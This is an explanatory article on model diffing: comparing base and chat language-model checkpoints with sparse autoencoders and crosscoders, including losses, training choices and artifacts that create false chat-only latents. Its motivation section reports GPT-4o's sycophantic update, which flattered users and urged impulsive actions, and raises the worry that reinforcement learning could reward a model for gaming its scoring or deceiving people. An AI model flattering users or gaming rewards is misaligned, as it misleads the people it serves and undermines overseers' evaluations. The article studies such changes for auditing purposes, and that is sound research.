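# Comparing base, chat and intermediate language models with crosscoders and sparse autoencoders

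## What model diffing compares and why

Model diffing compares the internal computations of two or more versions of a language model to find what training added, removed or changed. The usual pair is a base model, trained to continue general text, and the chat model that a developer makes by training the base model further as an assistant. The name comes from the "diff" tool in software, which lists the lines that changed between two versions of a program so that programmers can review those lines instead of rereading the whole program.

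Further training can slightly change almost any of a neural network's billions of numerical weights, so a list of the changed weights could be nearly as long as the model itself, and a reviewer could learn little from it. Much of the work in model diffing therefore goes into finding a unit of comparison that is closer to a concept than to a number.

### Training stages and checkpoints

A chat model is the product of a series of training runs, each starting from the weights of the previous one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the full series for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. In pretraining, the model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over as many as 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code. It then goes through "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens weighted towards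 mathematics, code and question answering. A shorter stage on long documents completes the base model.

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or instruction tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses to requests. Preference training uses pairs of responses and makes the better one in each pair more likely relative to the worse. The Olmo team did this with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common algorithm. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Some of the scores in Olmo 3's RL training come from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

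A saved copy of the weights at any point in this chain is a checkpoint, and outsiders can compare only the checkpoints that a developer releases. Many developers publish only the final model. Alibaba, for instance, has not released a base model for Qwen 3 32B, so nobody outside the company can diff that model against its starting point. Ettinger and colleagues released every intermediate checkpoint. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies another release with checkpoints from each major stage, and *Represented but misread* (2026) follows three such open families stage by stage: OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5.

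The order of stages varies. Apertus 1.5 goes through reinforcement learning before DPO, while the two Olmo generations go through it afterward. Olmo 3's post-training also branches. One branch produces a model that reasons at length before answering, another produces a conversational model, and a third applies reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT. If a change appears in the third branch, researchers can rule out imitation of example responses in SFT as its cause.

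The distinction between base and chat models is not clean. The Olmo team deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in midtraining to prepare the model for later training. Its base model has therefore already been trained on text much like an assistant's, and a concept that seems to come from instruction tuning may have been learned earlier.

### Activations and superposition

Researchers compare the activations of each checkpoint. A language model passes every token through a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a vector of activations for that token, which is a long list of numbers. The vector usually comes from the residual stream, a running sum that each layer takes as input and adds its output to. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model often used in this research, the vector has 2,304 entries.

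Running the same text through a base model and its chat model produces two such vectors for every token. Subtracting one from the other gives a vector that combines the changes in every concept represented at that token, and its 2,304 entries are unlabeled.

Researchers rely on two assumptions to decompose such a vector, and Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) state both in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. One is that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations (or, more generally, as a low-dimensional subspace). The more strongly the concept applies, the further the activation extends along that direction. If refusal were one direction and French another, the activation for a refusal in French would have a component along each.

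The other assumption, superposition, is that a model can represent many more concepts than its vectors have dimensions. A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more if the directions may overlap slightly. When directions overlap, an active concept produces a faint false reading along every direction that overlaps with its own. These false readings stay tolerable as long as concepts are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one token.

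Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* that, under superposition, most concepts are spread across combinations of neurons rather than having one neuron each. Comparing two models neuron by neuron therefore reveals little about how they differ. Both assumptions are still hypotheses, and whatever a dictionary method finds depends on them being roughly right.

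### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to find those directions. It learns a large dictionary of them, usually with many more entries than the activation has dimensions, and reconstructs each activation as a sum of only a few entries. The entries are called latents. A latent is something the SAE learned, and whether it matches a concept the model itself represents has to be tested.

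An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation $a$ and computes how active each latent is:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a matrix and $b_{\text{enc}}$ a vector, both learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so that a latent is either off or active to some positive degree. The decoder then rebuilds the activation. Each latent $i$ has a decoder vector $d_i$, the direction that it adds:

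$$\hat{a} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts all of these quantities to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large number of tokens:

$$L = \|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\, \|d_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which increases in proportion to the activation of each latent and is scaled by the constant $\lambda$. The penalty also multiplies each activation by $\|d_i\|$, the length of the latent's decoder vector. Without this factor, the SAE could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving all its latent activations and doubling all its decoder vectors. This loss is the single-layer case of the one that Lindsey and colleagues use.

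Take an activation with three entries, $a = (1.88,\ 2.34,\ 1.00)$, and two latents with decoder vectors $d_1 = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$ and $d_2 = (0,\ 0,\ 1)$, each of length 1. Leave out the bias. If the encoder gives $f_1 = 3$ and $f_2 = 1$, the decoder produces

$$3 \times (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0) + 1 \times (0,\ 0,\ 1) = (1.8,\ 2.4,\ 1.0)$$

This reconstruction misses the true activation by $(0.08,\ -0.06,\ 0)$, a squared error of 0.01. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is $0.1 \times (3 + 1) = 0.4$, and the loss is 0.41. Switching the second latent off would lower the penalty by 0.1 but raise the squared error by 1, so the latent stays on.

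The L1 penalty shrinks latent activations below the values that give the best reconstruction. In the same example, lowering both activations by 0.05, to 2.95 and 0.95, raises the error to 0.015 but reduces the penalty to 0.39, so the loss falls slightly to 0.405. The penalty also removes weak latents altogether. A latent that could account for only 0.04 of the activation would reduce the squared error by 0.0016 but add 0.004 to the penalty, so the loss is lower with that latent off. This distortion is modest in a single model, but it causes more trouble when two models share one dictionary and a concept is weaker in one of them.

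After training, a researcher reads the passages that activate a latent most strongly and guesses what it represents. An ordinary SAE describes only one model, and dictionary methods for diffing extend it to two or more in different ways. The best known, the crosscoder, trains a single dictionary on the activations of several models at once.

### The case for comparing versions

Minder and colleagues give the main argument for model diffing. Fine-tuning typically uses far less compute than pretraining, which is where a model acquires its general knowledge and most of its internal mechanisms. The changes from fine-tuning should therefore be limited in scope, and perhaps few enough to inspect, whereas explaining a whole model is a much larger task. For example, pretraining, midtraining and the long-document stage of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took about 47 days, mostly on 1,024 GPUs.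 Post-training took about 9 days, including time spent testing learning rates and dealing with an unstable cluster.

Fine-tuning's low compute is a reason to investigate what it changes, but doesn't prove that the changes are few. Compute measures the amount of training, and a short run could still slightly alter thousands of concepts. Earlier studies proposed that fine-tuning mostly repurposes abilities a model already has, but Minder and colleagues consider conclusive evidence for this hard to find.

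The gap in compute is also closing. After the first release of Olmo 3, the team continued its best reinforcement learning (RL) run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, a little over a tenth of the GPU time of the initial pretraining stage. By xAI's own account, reported in Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, the company used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives a reason to expect more of the same: once pretraining has produced a strong enough starting point, a larger share of any extra compute should go to RL. If this continues, the compute figures will no longer support the claim that a diff is small enough to read, and that claim will have to rest on what researchers find in diffs.

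A second reason to compare models is that fine-tuning often introduces problem behaviours such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), as Minder and colleagues point out. They also worry that RL on long tasks could reward a model for gaming its scoring or for deceiving people. Lindsey and colleagues note that many theoretical arguments about AI risk focus on fine-tuned models, especially those trained with RL. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a companion post to the paper by Minder and colleagues, concedes in a footnote that base models can probably behave in these ways too. Fine-tuning likely changes how often a behaviour appears and what triggers it. This makes the diff harder to interpret, since the relevant change may be a new trigger for a concept the base model already had.

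The same post opens with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which made the model strikingly sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. Each such update involved new post-training, with supervised fine-tuning on a base model followed by RL with a weighted mix of reward signals. This one combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the combination weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later.

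The company's offline evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model before release seemed to like it, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. Both *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) and Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) stress that an evaluation can detect only what its designers chose to measure. A diff is supposed to avoid this limit by listing changes without anyone having to name them beforehand. Anthropic suggests that comparing the updated GPT-4o with its predecessor could have flagged the sycophancy before release.

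A model diff might have revealed the sycophancy in GPT-4o before release, but the example fits the argument for diffing less well than those who use it imply. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but they had no test for it in place. Some of the company's expert testers had also reported that the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway because the user data looked good. A diff would have given the people in charge one more warning to weigh against that data.

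### From the Clarity team to crosscoders

Researchers had long compared neural networks, but mostly as wholes. Lindsey and colleagues describe several earlier methods, including "model stitching" (2015), which uses a translation layer to plug one network's representations into the middle of another, and SVCCA (2017), which uses correlations to score how similar two networks' representations are. Such a score can show that two models differ, but not which concepts account for the difference.

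Lindsey and colleagues trace model diffing proper to OpenAI's Clarity team, which formulated the problem in 2018 as a way to make safety audits easier. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post about the ideas of the team's leader, describes model diffing as a systematic comparison of models in terms of high-level concepts. The post proposes using diffs to let an overseer inspect how a model changes during training. It also describes an "auditing game", in which one researcher secretly alters a network and another tries to find the alteration using only interpretability tools. Later tests of diffing methods on models with planted changes use the same approach.

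For some years, model diffing had no general method. In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a candidate, the crosscoder, in a note they asked readers to treat like results from a lab meeting. The term "model diffing" has since come to cover more. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies it to comparisons of models from different developers, which share no base model, and *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* applies it to methods that need only a model's outputs.

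### What differs, what it causes, and when it arose

Researchers might use a diff to answer three questions, and they can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another. The simplest question is what differs between two versions of a model. A dictionary method answers it with a list of latents that matter more in one version than in the other. This list is only a description, and even so it can be wrong if training the dictionary created the apparent difference.

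A difference between models may not cause the behaviour it accompanies. For example, a latent that is active whenever a chat model flatters someone might cause the flattery, or it might only indicate that the user wants praise. To find out, researchers commonly use steering, which Anthropic describes as suppressing or amplifying the latent's direction while the model runs and checking whether the behaviour weakens or grows.

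Neither the list nor the intervention shows when the difference arose. Comparing a base model with a finished chat model covers every stage of post-training at once, so the difference could come from SFT, preference training or RL. Anthropic states that its method does not determine the origin of what it finds, which could be a deliberate choice by the developer or an accident of the data. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a latent that is new to the chat model from one the base model already had that now activates in different places. Tracing a disposition, such as a tendency to flatter or deceive, to the stage that produced it requires checkpoints from between the stages.

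A diff of the two released versions of GPT-4o might have found latents related to flattery, and steering might have confirmed that they drove the behaviour. But the diff could not have shown whether the thumbs ratings, one of the other changes, or only the combination caused it. To separate these possibilities, OpenAI would have had to train further versions that each left out one of the changes, and compare them too.

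## Setting up and training a crosscoder

Before training a crosscoder, a researcher must choose two models, a layer, a body of text, a chat format, a common scale for the activations and a dictionary size. These choices limit what the crosscoder can find. Anthropic's 2024 note did not specify some of them, including the text the team had used. Within a week, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, repeated the experiment on a small open model and published the trained crosscoder, code and settings.

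### The models and the layer

Kissane and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat model. A base model and its chat model are the easiest pair to compare. They have the same number of layers and normally the same tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), so the two activations for each token can be paired directly.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* pairs two unrelated models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. Unrelated models may have activation vectors of different dimensions, but a crosscoder can handle this because it has a separate encoder matrix and decoder matrix for each model. Different tokenizers are harder to handle because they split text in different places, so the researchers had to match up corresponding stretches of text before they could pair activations.

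The choice of models also determines how much training could have produced the differences between them. Besides base and chat models, Minder and colleagues compared Gemma's chat model with a medical version of it, and a small DeepSeek reasoning model with a version that Nvidia had trained further with reinforcement learning. In both cases, much less training separates the two models than separates a base model from its chat model.

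Most crosscoders for model diffing are trained on activations from a single layer, usually the middle one. Kissane and colleagues used the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B at the input to layer 14 of 26, counting from zero. Minder and colleagues used the same point, the output of layer 13, because earlier work comparing layers led them to expect the richest representations there.

A result from Lindsey and colleagues fits this choice. They trained one crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size, then looked for groups of layers that tended to share latents. The early layers of all three models formed one group and the late layers another, but the middle layers of the smallest model formed a separate group from those of the two larger models. So the middle layers differed most clearly across these models, although the models varied in size, not in post-training.

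Later layers may also be worth examining. Minder and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning changed mainly the upper layers. In a crosscoder that Lindsey and colleagues trained on all the layers of an 18-layer model, most latents were strongest at one layer and faded, often gradually, in the layers before and after it. A crosscoder trained only on the middle layer could therefore miss a concept that peaks near the output, or capture it only weakly. Minder and colleagues studied only middle layers and make no firm claims about the others.

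### The text and the chat format

A crosscoder learns latents only for concepts that occur in its training text. Web text contains few conversations with an assistant, and chat logs leave out much of what a base model represents, so researchers mix the two. Kissane and colleagues used 400 million tokens, half from the Pile, a large public text collection, and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million real conversations with chatbots. Minder and colleagues used 100 million tokens each from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They also mixed LMSYS conversations with 39 million tokens of medical text for the medical pair and with 50 million tokens of mathematical reasoning for the reasoning pair.

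In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a follow-up from Anthropic, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) tested what the chat half of the training data contributes. When they trained on pretraining text alone, the number of latents exclusive to one model fell by about 20%. One might expect a larger drop if most of the differences between a base model and an assistant appeared only in conversation.

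The assistant answers in the chat half of the training data come from LMSYS conversations, and Gemma did not write them. Minder and colleagues point out that these answers are unlike the text Gemma's chat model would produce. In this half, the crosscoder is therefore trained mostly on Gemma's activations on other chatbots' answers. If a disposition appears mainly when the model generates its own text, the training data may contain few examples of it.

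Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed template, in which special tokens mark where each turn begins and ends. Kissane and colleagues found that Gemma's official template often broke the base model, so they used plain text for both models, with the labels "User:" and "Assistant:" in front of the turns. If they had used the template for the chat model only, the two models would have read different tokens before each message, and some of the difference between their activations would have come from the input.

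They weren't sure this was principled, because they suspected that some chat-specific latents would be active mainly on the special tokens. Minder and colleagues later kept the official template and confirmed this when they found that 40% of the chat-only latents in one of their crosscoders were active mostly on template tokens. Using plain labels may therefore leave out a good part of what post-training changed, but with the official template, some of the apparent difference may come from the base model's inability to handle those tokens rather than from anything the chat model learned.

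Meta's Llama models have very different embeddings (the vectors a model looks up for each input token) for some template tokens. As a compromise, Minder and colleagues kept the template's structure but replaced several of the special tokens with ordinary ones, such as a double line break or a row of hash signs.

In any format, the special start token that opens each sequence needs separate treatment, because its activation typically has a much larger norm than the others. Kissane and colleagues left these activations out, fearing that they would destabilise training or use up latents. They shuffled the remaining activations so that each training batch contained 4,096 tokens from many texts.

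### The scale of the activations

The loss of a crosscoder adds up the squared errors for the two models. If the chat model's activations are 10% longer than the base model's, the same proportional error counts 21% more, and training will prioritise reconstructing the chat model's activations. The code for the replication, *crosscoder model diff replication*, prevents this by rescaling each model's activations separately so that their average length equals the square root of the vector's dimension, which is 48 for the 2,304-entry vectors in Gemma 2 2B.

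Rescaling also makes it fairer to compare the lengths of the decoder vectors, which is how researchers decide whether a latent belongs to one model or both. Minder and colleagues found that activations were larger in Gemma's chat model than in its base model, which shifted the scores of shared latents towards the chat model. But scaling each model's activations separately erases any overall difference in size, so a crosscoder trained on them can't show whether post-training made a model represent everything more strongly.

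### The size of the dictionary

Kissane and colleagues used 16,384 latents, about seven times the dimension of the activation vector. Minder and colleagues used 73,728, or 32 times the dimension. A larger dictionary can separate more concepts but takes more computation to train. By Lindsey and colleagues' calculation for layers, a crosscoder on two sets of activations takes as much computation as two ordinary SAEs that each have as many latents as the crosscoder. Gemma 2 2B is a small model, and Minder and colleagues report that training each crosscoder on it took about 10 hours on a single GPU, plus about 8 hours per model to collect the activations.

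The researcher must also decide how many latents should be active on a typical token. An L1 penalty controls this number only indirectly, through the constant $\lambda$, so the researcher has to train the crosscoder to find out how many latents remain active. Kissane and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 2 and got an average of 81 active latents per token. They describe their settings as defaults based on experience with SAEs and didn't tune them systematically.

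BatchTopK, the sparsity rule that most later work uses, lets the researcher directly set the average number of active latents per token, $k$. For a batch of $n$ tokens, it keeps the $n \times k$ strongest latent activations and sets the others to zero. With $k = 100$ and 4,000 tokens, it keeps 400,000 activations, but a complex token can have 150 of them and a simple one 50. To rank the activations, Minder and colleagues multiply each by the sum of the lengths of the latent's two decoder vectors, so that a latent with tiny decoder vectors doesn't rank high merely because its activation is large. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking so that the crosscoder can process a single token without a batch.

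| Crosscoder | Models | Training text | Latents | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 400 million tokens, half Pile and half LMSYS | 16,384 | 81 |
| Minder and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 100 million tokens each from FineWeb and LMSYS | 73,728 | about 100 |
| *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B | 100 million pairs of activations, half FineWeb and half LMSYS | 131,072 | 200 |

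Minder and colleagues found that the initial length of the decoder vectors was crucial to successful training. On Gemma, 0.05 worked for their L1 crosscoder and 1.0 for the BatchTopK version, while the BatchTopK crosscoder for Llama 3.1 8B needed 0.3. For Llama, they also started with 1,000 active latents per token and reduced this to 200 over the first 5,000 steps, because otherwise many latents died (stopped activating on any text).

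### The encoder, the decoders and the loss

For each token, the crosscoder takes the base model's activation $a^{\text{base}}$ and the chat model's activation $a^{\text{chat}}$. The encoder multiplies each by its own matrix, adds the results and computes a single activation for every latent:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{base}}\,a^{\text{base}} + W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{chat}}\,a^{\text{chat}} + b_{\text{enc}})$$

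Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from the same $f$. Latent $i$ has one decoder vector for each model:

$$\hat{a}^{\text{base}} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{base}} + b_{\text{dec}}^{\text{base}} \qquad\quad \hat{a}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{chat}} + b_{\text{dec}}^{\text{chat}}$$

The loss has a reconstruction error for each model and one sparsity penalty:

$$L = \|a^{\text{base}} - \hat{a}^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|a^{\text{chat}} - \hat{a}^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left(\|d_i^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

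A BatchTopK crosscoder drops the last term and limits the number of active latents instead.

Suppose a latent has the decoder vectors $d^{\text{chat}} = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$, of length 1, and $d^{\text{base}} = (0.3,\ 0.4,\ 0)$, of length 0.5. On a token where its activation is 3, it adds $(1.8,\ 2.4,\ 0)$ to the chat reconstruction and $(0.9,\ 1.2,\ 0)$ to the base reconstruction. As this crosscoder models it, the concept has the same direction in both models and is twice as strong in the chat model. The latent contributes $3 \times (1 + 0.5) = 4.5$ to the penalty, before multiplication by $\lambda$.

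Because both models share the activation $f_i$, a latent represents whatever is present on the same tokens in both. Its direction can differ between the models, which is necessary for comparing models with different architectures. Lindsey and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Yun and colleagues, who used a single dictionary to trace concepts through the layers of one model and so treated a concept as the same only where it kept the same direction. But because the activation is shared, one latent can't express a change in when a concept applies. If the chat model uses a concept on more tokens than the base model does, the crosscoder needs additional latents to describe the extra cases.

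A crosscoder may miss some differences between the models because of its bias vectors $b_{\text{dec}}$, which add the same vector on every token and aren't subject to the penalty. A commenter on the post by Kissane and colleagues pointed out that fine-tuning might make a concept active all the time, and the crosscoder could then represent it in the chat model's bias and avoid the penalty for using a latent. The concept would be missing from any list of chat-only latents. This seems like it could happen to a disposition that affects everything an assistant writes, though nobody in the exchange tested it.

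After training, researchers check how well the crosscoder reconstructs the activations. Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder explained about 78% of the variance in each model's activations, so its squared error was about 22% of the squared error from always guessing the average activation. Minder and colleagues' larger L1 crosscoder explained about 85% of the variance on held-out text.

Kissane and colleagues also ran each model with its real activation replaced by the reconstruction. The loss for predicting the next token rose by 0.49 in the base model and 0.45 in the chat model. They report this as recovering about 95% of the loss, relative to replacing the activation with zeros. Zeros are a weak baseline, since by the same figures they raise the loss by more than 10, which leaves the model barely able to predict anything. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, a rise of 0.49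 means that the model typically gives the correct next token about 39% less probability. The dictionary is good enough to study, as Kissane and colleagues say, but it leaves out a good deal, which could include differences between the two models.

### Why the penalty adds the two lengths

Apart from the penalty, a crosscoder is an ordinary SAE trained on the base and chat activations concatenated into one vector. For Gemma 2 2B, that vector has 4,608 entries. The crosscoder's penalty multiplies each latent's activation by the sum of the lengths of its two decoder vectors, $\|d_i^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|$, whereas an ordinary SAE would use the length of the two vectors concatenated, $\sqrt{\|d_i^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|^2}$.

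A latent whose decoder vectors have lengths 0.6 and 0.8 has a joint length of $\sqrt{0.36 + 0.64} = 1.0$, while the sum of the lengths is 1.4. For a latent that exists in only one model, with a decoder vector of length 1 there and 0 in the other, both measures equal 1.0. Penalizing the joint length therefore treats the two latents alike, but penalizing the sum gives the exclusive latent a penalty that is lower by 0.4, so training will favor it wherever it reconstructs the activations nearly as well.

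The contrast is sharper for latents that are already close to exclusive. For a latent with a chat vector of length 1 and a base vector of length 0.05, removing the base vector would lower the joint length only from 1.00125 to 1, a saving of about 0.001. It would lower the sum from 1.05 to 1, a saving forty times as large. The penalty in an SAE on the long vector barely pushes such small vectors toward zero, so its latents would seldom be cleanly exclusive. With the crosscoder's penalty, a small base vector remains only if it reduces the base model's reconstruction error by enough to offset the penalty it adds.

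Anthropic's results agree with this. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that penalizing the summed lengths leads to latents with a substantial decoder vector in only one model, and that penalizing the joint length does not. Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their experiments, but they note that the joint length gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the total number of active latents. They would consider using it when finding model-specific latents doesn't matter.

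A latent that looks exclusive to the chat model may not reflect a real difference, because the penalty can push its base vector to zero even when the base model represents the concept, only more weakly. Minder and colleagues found that many chat-only latents in L1 crosscoders are false for this reason and a related one. When latents are scarce, there is also an opposing pressure towards shared latents, because each one reduces the error in two models at once. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that the exclusive latents in their crosscoders tended to be active on many seemingly unrelated texts.

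### Relative decoder norm

To sort the latents after training, researchers compare the lengths of each one's two decoder vectors. Minder and colleagues use this score, the relative decoder norm:

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d^{\text{chat}}\|,\ \|d^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

A latent with a chat length of 1.0 and a base length of 0.05 has a score of $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 0.95) = 0.975$, so it is almost entirely specific to the chat model. If the base length is 0.9 instead, the score is $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 0.1) = 0.55$, and the latent is shared. Minder and colleagues initialize their crosscoders with identical weights for the two models, so every latent starts training with a score of exactly 0.5.

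Minder and colleagues call a latent base-only if its score is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. A chat-only latent can therefore have a base vector up to a fifth as long as its chat vector. In a shared latent, the shorter vector is at least 80% as long as the longer one. Some latents fall between the categories, such as the one in the earlier example, which is twice as strong in the chat model as in the base model and scores 0.75.

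Cut-offs and formulas vary between groups. Kissane and colleagues count latents from 0.3 to 0.7 as shared, while Mishra-Sharma and colleagues call a latent exclusive only below 0.05 or above 0.95. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* divides one model's decoder length by the sum of both models' decoder lengths. Under that formula, the two worked examples score 0.95 and 0.53 instead of 0.975 and 0.55.

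These differences can change how a latent is classified. In the same paper, the 500 latents that leaned furthest towards Llama in a standard crosscoder had an average score of 0.89. A latent with that score has a Qwen vector about an eighth as long as its Llama vector. With a cut-off of 0.9, it just misses being classified as exclusive to Llama under that paper's formula, but it passes under the formula of Minder and colleagues, which gives it 0.94. Comparing counts from two papers therefore requires checking both the formula and the cut-offs.

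### What the first crosscoders found

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic chat model, and its base model. When they plotted the relative lengths of the decoder vectors, the latents fell into three obvious groups: base only, chat only and shared. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive latents, together less than 1% of the dictionary.

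Several base-only latents represented conversations between a human and an assistant that clash with the way Anthropic trains Claude to behave. One was active on dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. Lindsey and colleagues say that they picked their examples by hand and could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents. They often found clearly interpretable latents when they instead started from a token of interest and looked at which latents were active on it.

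In almost all of the shared latents, the two decoder vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, as expected if the latent meant the same thing in both models. But in a few thousand, the correlation between the two vectors was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the chat model uses these concepts, which the base model already had, in a new way, but they did not investigate further. If they are right, there are roughly as many of these reused concepts as there are exclusive latents in either model. A search based on relative decoder norm alone would miss all of these latents, because their two vectors have similar lengths. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later found that such latents tend to be narrow, with many active on a single kind of token.

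Kissane and colleagues reproduced the three groups on Gemma 2 2B. As in the Claude crosscoder, the vast majority of shared latents had closely aligned decoder vectors, but in a few the two vectors pointed in unrelated or opposed directions. The replication showed that the pattern did not depend on Anthropic's models or code, which was useful because outsiders could not inspect the Claude crosscoder.

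Kissane and colleagues looked at only a few latents and, like Anthropic, chose the most interesting ones. A base-only latent appeared to activate where an assistant begins to answer an instruction. A chat-only latent appeared to activate at the end of an instruction, often just before the answer. A typical shared latent activated at the end of an acronym in parentheses and made a closing parenthesis more likely in both models.

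The two exclusive latents in this sample are active at almost the same point in a conversation. Kissane and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have to replace the base model's outdated representations of users and assistants. If so, such a pair reflects a single change, and neither latent is evidence that a model gained or lost the ability to recognise where an answer starts.

The counts replicated less well. Kissane and colleagues found about 225 chat-only latents and about 60 base-only ones, whereas Lindsey and colleagues had found similar numbers of each. Kissane and colleagues could not say whether the imbalance came from Gemma 2 2B itself or from their training setup.

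Mishra-Sharma and colleagues kept finding nearly equal numbers of concepts exclusive to each of the Anthropic models they compared. To find out why, they built artificial activations in which they knew how many concepts were exclusive to each model. The crosscoder's counts followed the true proportions, so the method itself doesn't force the two counts to match. Leaving out the chat transcripts didn't make the counts for Anthropic's models less equal either.

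They then tried a different kind of artificial data, in which the two models shared all their concepts but did not always use them on the same inputs. Concepts that the two models seldom used on the same input appeared as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think that something like this could explain at least part of the symmetry in the Claude models. For example, the base model might represent an assistant refusing a request, while the chat model has a similar concept that also depends on what the human asked.

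The counts also depend on the dictionary. Minder and colleagues applied their own cut-offs to the crosscoder of Kissane and colleagues and counted 265 chat-only latents, 98 base-only, 14,652 shared and 1,369 that fit no category. Their own L1 crosscoder, trained on the same two models at the same layer, had 3,176 chat-only latents and 1,437 base-only ones. Chat-only latents made up 1.6% of the earlier dictionary and 4.3% of theirs. Minder and colleagues suggest that the earlier crosscoder's smaller dictionary and missing chat template could explain why it had so few. Since the same two models yielded twelve times as many chat-only latents under a different setup, this count is a poor measure of how much post-training changed.

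## Chat-only latents that are not specific to the chat model

Relatively few of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the larger L1 crosscoder were interpretable, even though a chat-only latent should represent something that post-training added, and many such additions should be easy to recognise in an assistant. In *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders*, the preprint of their paper on sparsity artifacts, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to the L1 penalty.

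The penalty can leave a latent without a base vector even though both models represent the concept. Minder and colleagues describe two ways this can happen, which they call complete shrinkage and latent decoupling.

### Complete shrinkage

Complete shrinkage affects concepts that are present in both models but weaker in the base model. A one-dimensional example with the squared-error loss given earlier is enough to show how it works. On some token, let $c$ be the strength of the concept in the base activation, measured along the latent's direction after subtracting what other latents contribute. Let $b$ be the amount that the latent adds to the base reconstruction, which is its activation times the length of its base decoder vector. The part of the loss that depends on $b$ is

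$$(c - b)^2 + \lambda b$$

Its slope, $-2(c - b) + \lambda$, is zero at $b = c - \lambda/2$. If $c$ is below $\lambda/2$, this value would be negative, and the best the crosscoder can do is to set $b$ to zero:

$$b = \max\left(c - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\ 0\right)$$

Training therefore removes any contribution smaller than half the penalty weight. A latent has one base vector for all tokens, so over a whole dataset the relevant quantity is the average of $c$, weighted by the latent's activation.

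The penalty adds the two decoder lengths, so the same formula applies separately to the chat model. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and a concept has a strength of 1.2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. Training reduces the chat contribution to 0.7 and the base contribution to zero, which gives a relative decoder norm of 1.0, compared with 0.83 without the shrinkage. If the base strength is instead 0.6, half the chat strength, the contributions become 0.7 and 0.1, and the relative decoder norm is 0.93 instead of 0.75. In both cases the latent is on the chat-only list, though the base model clearly represents the concept.

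Under this loss, the $\lambda$ of 2 that Kissane and colleagues used would put the cut-off at 1, while activations have an average length of 48. That is small relative to the whole activation, but about 81 latents contribute to each activation, and some of them will contribute little. The loss printed in Minder and colleagues' paper uses the length of each error instead of its square. The cut-off then also depends on the size of the rest of the error, but the penalty still removes weak contributions.

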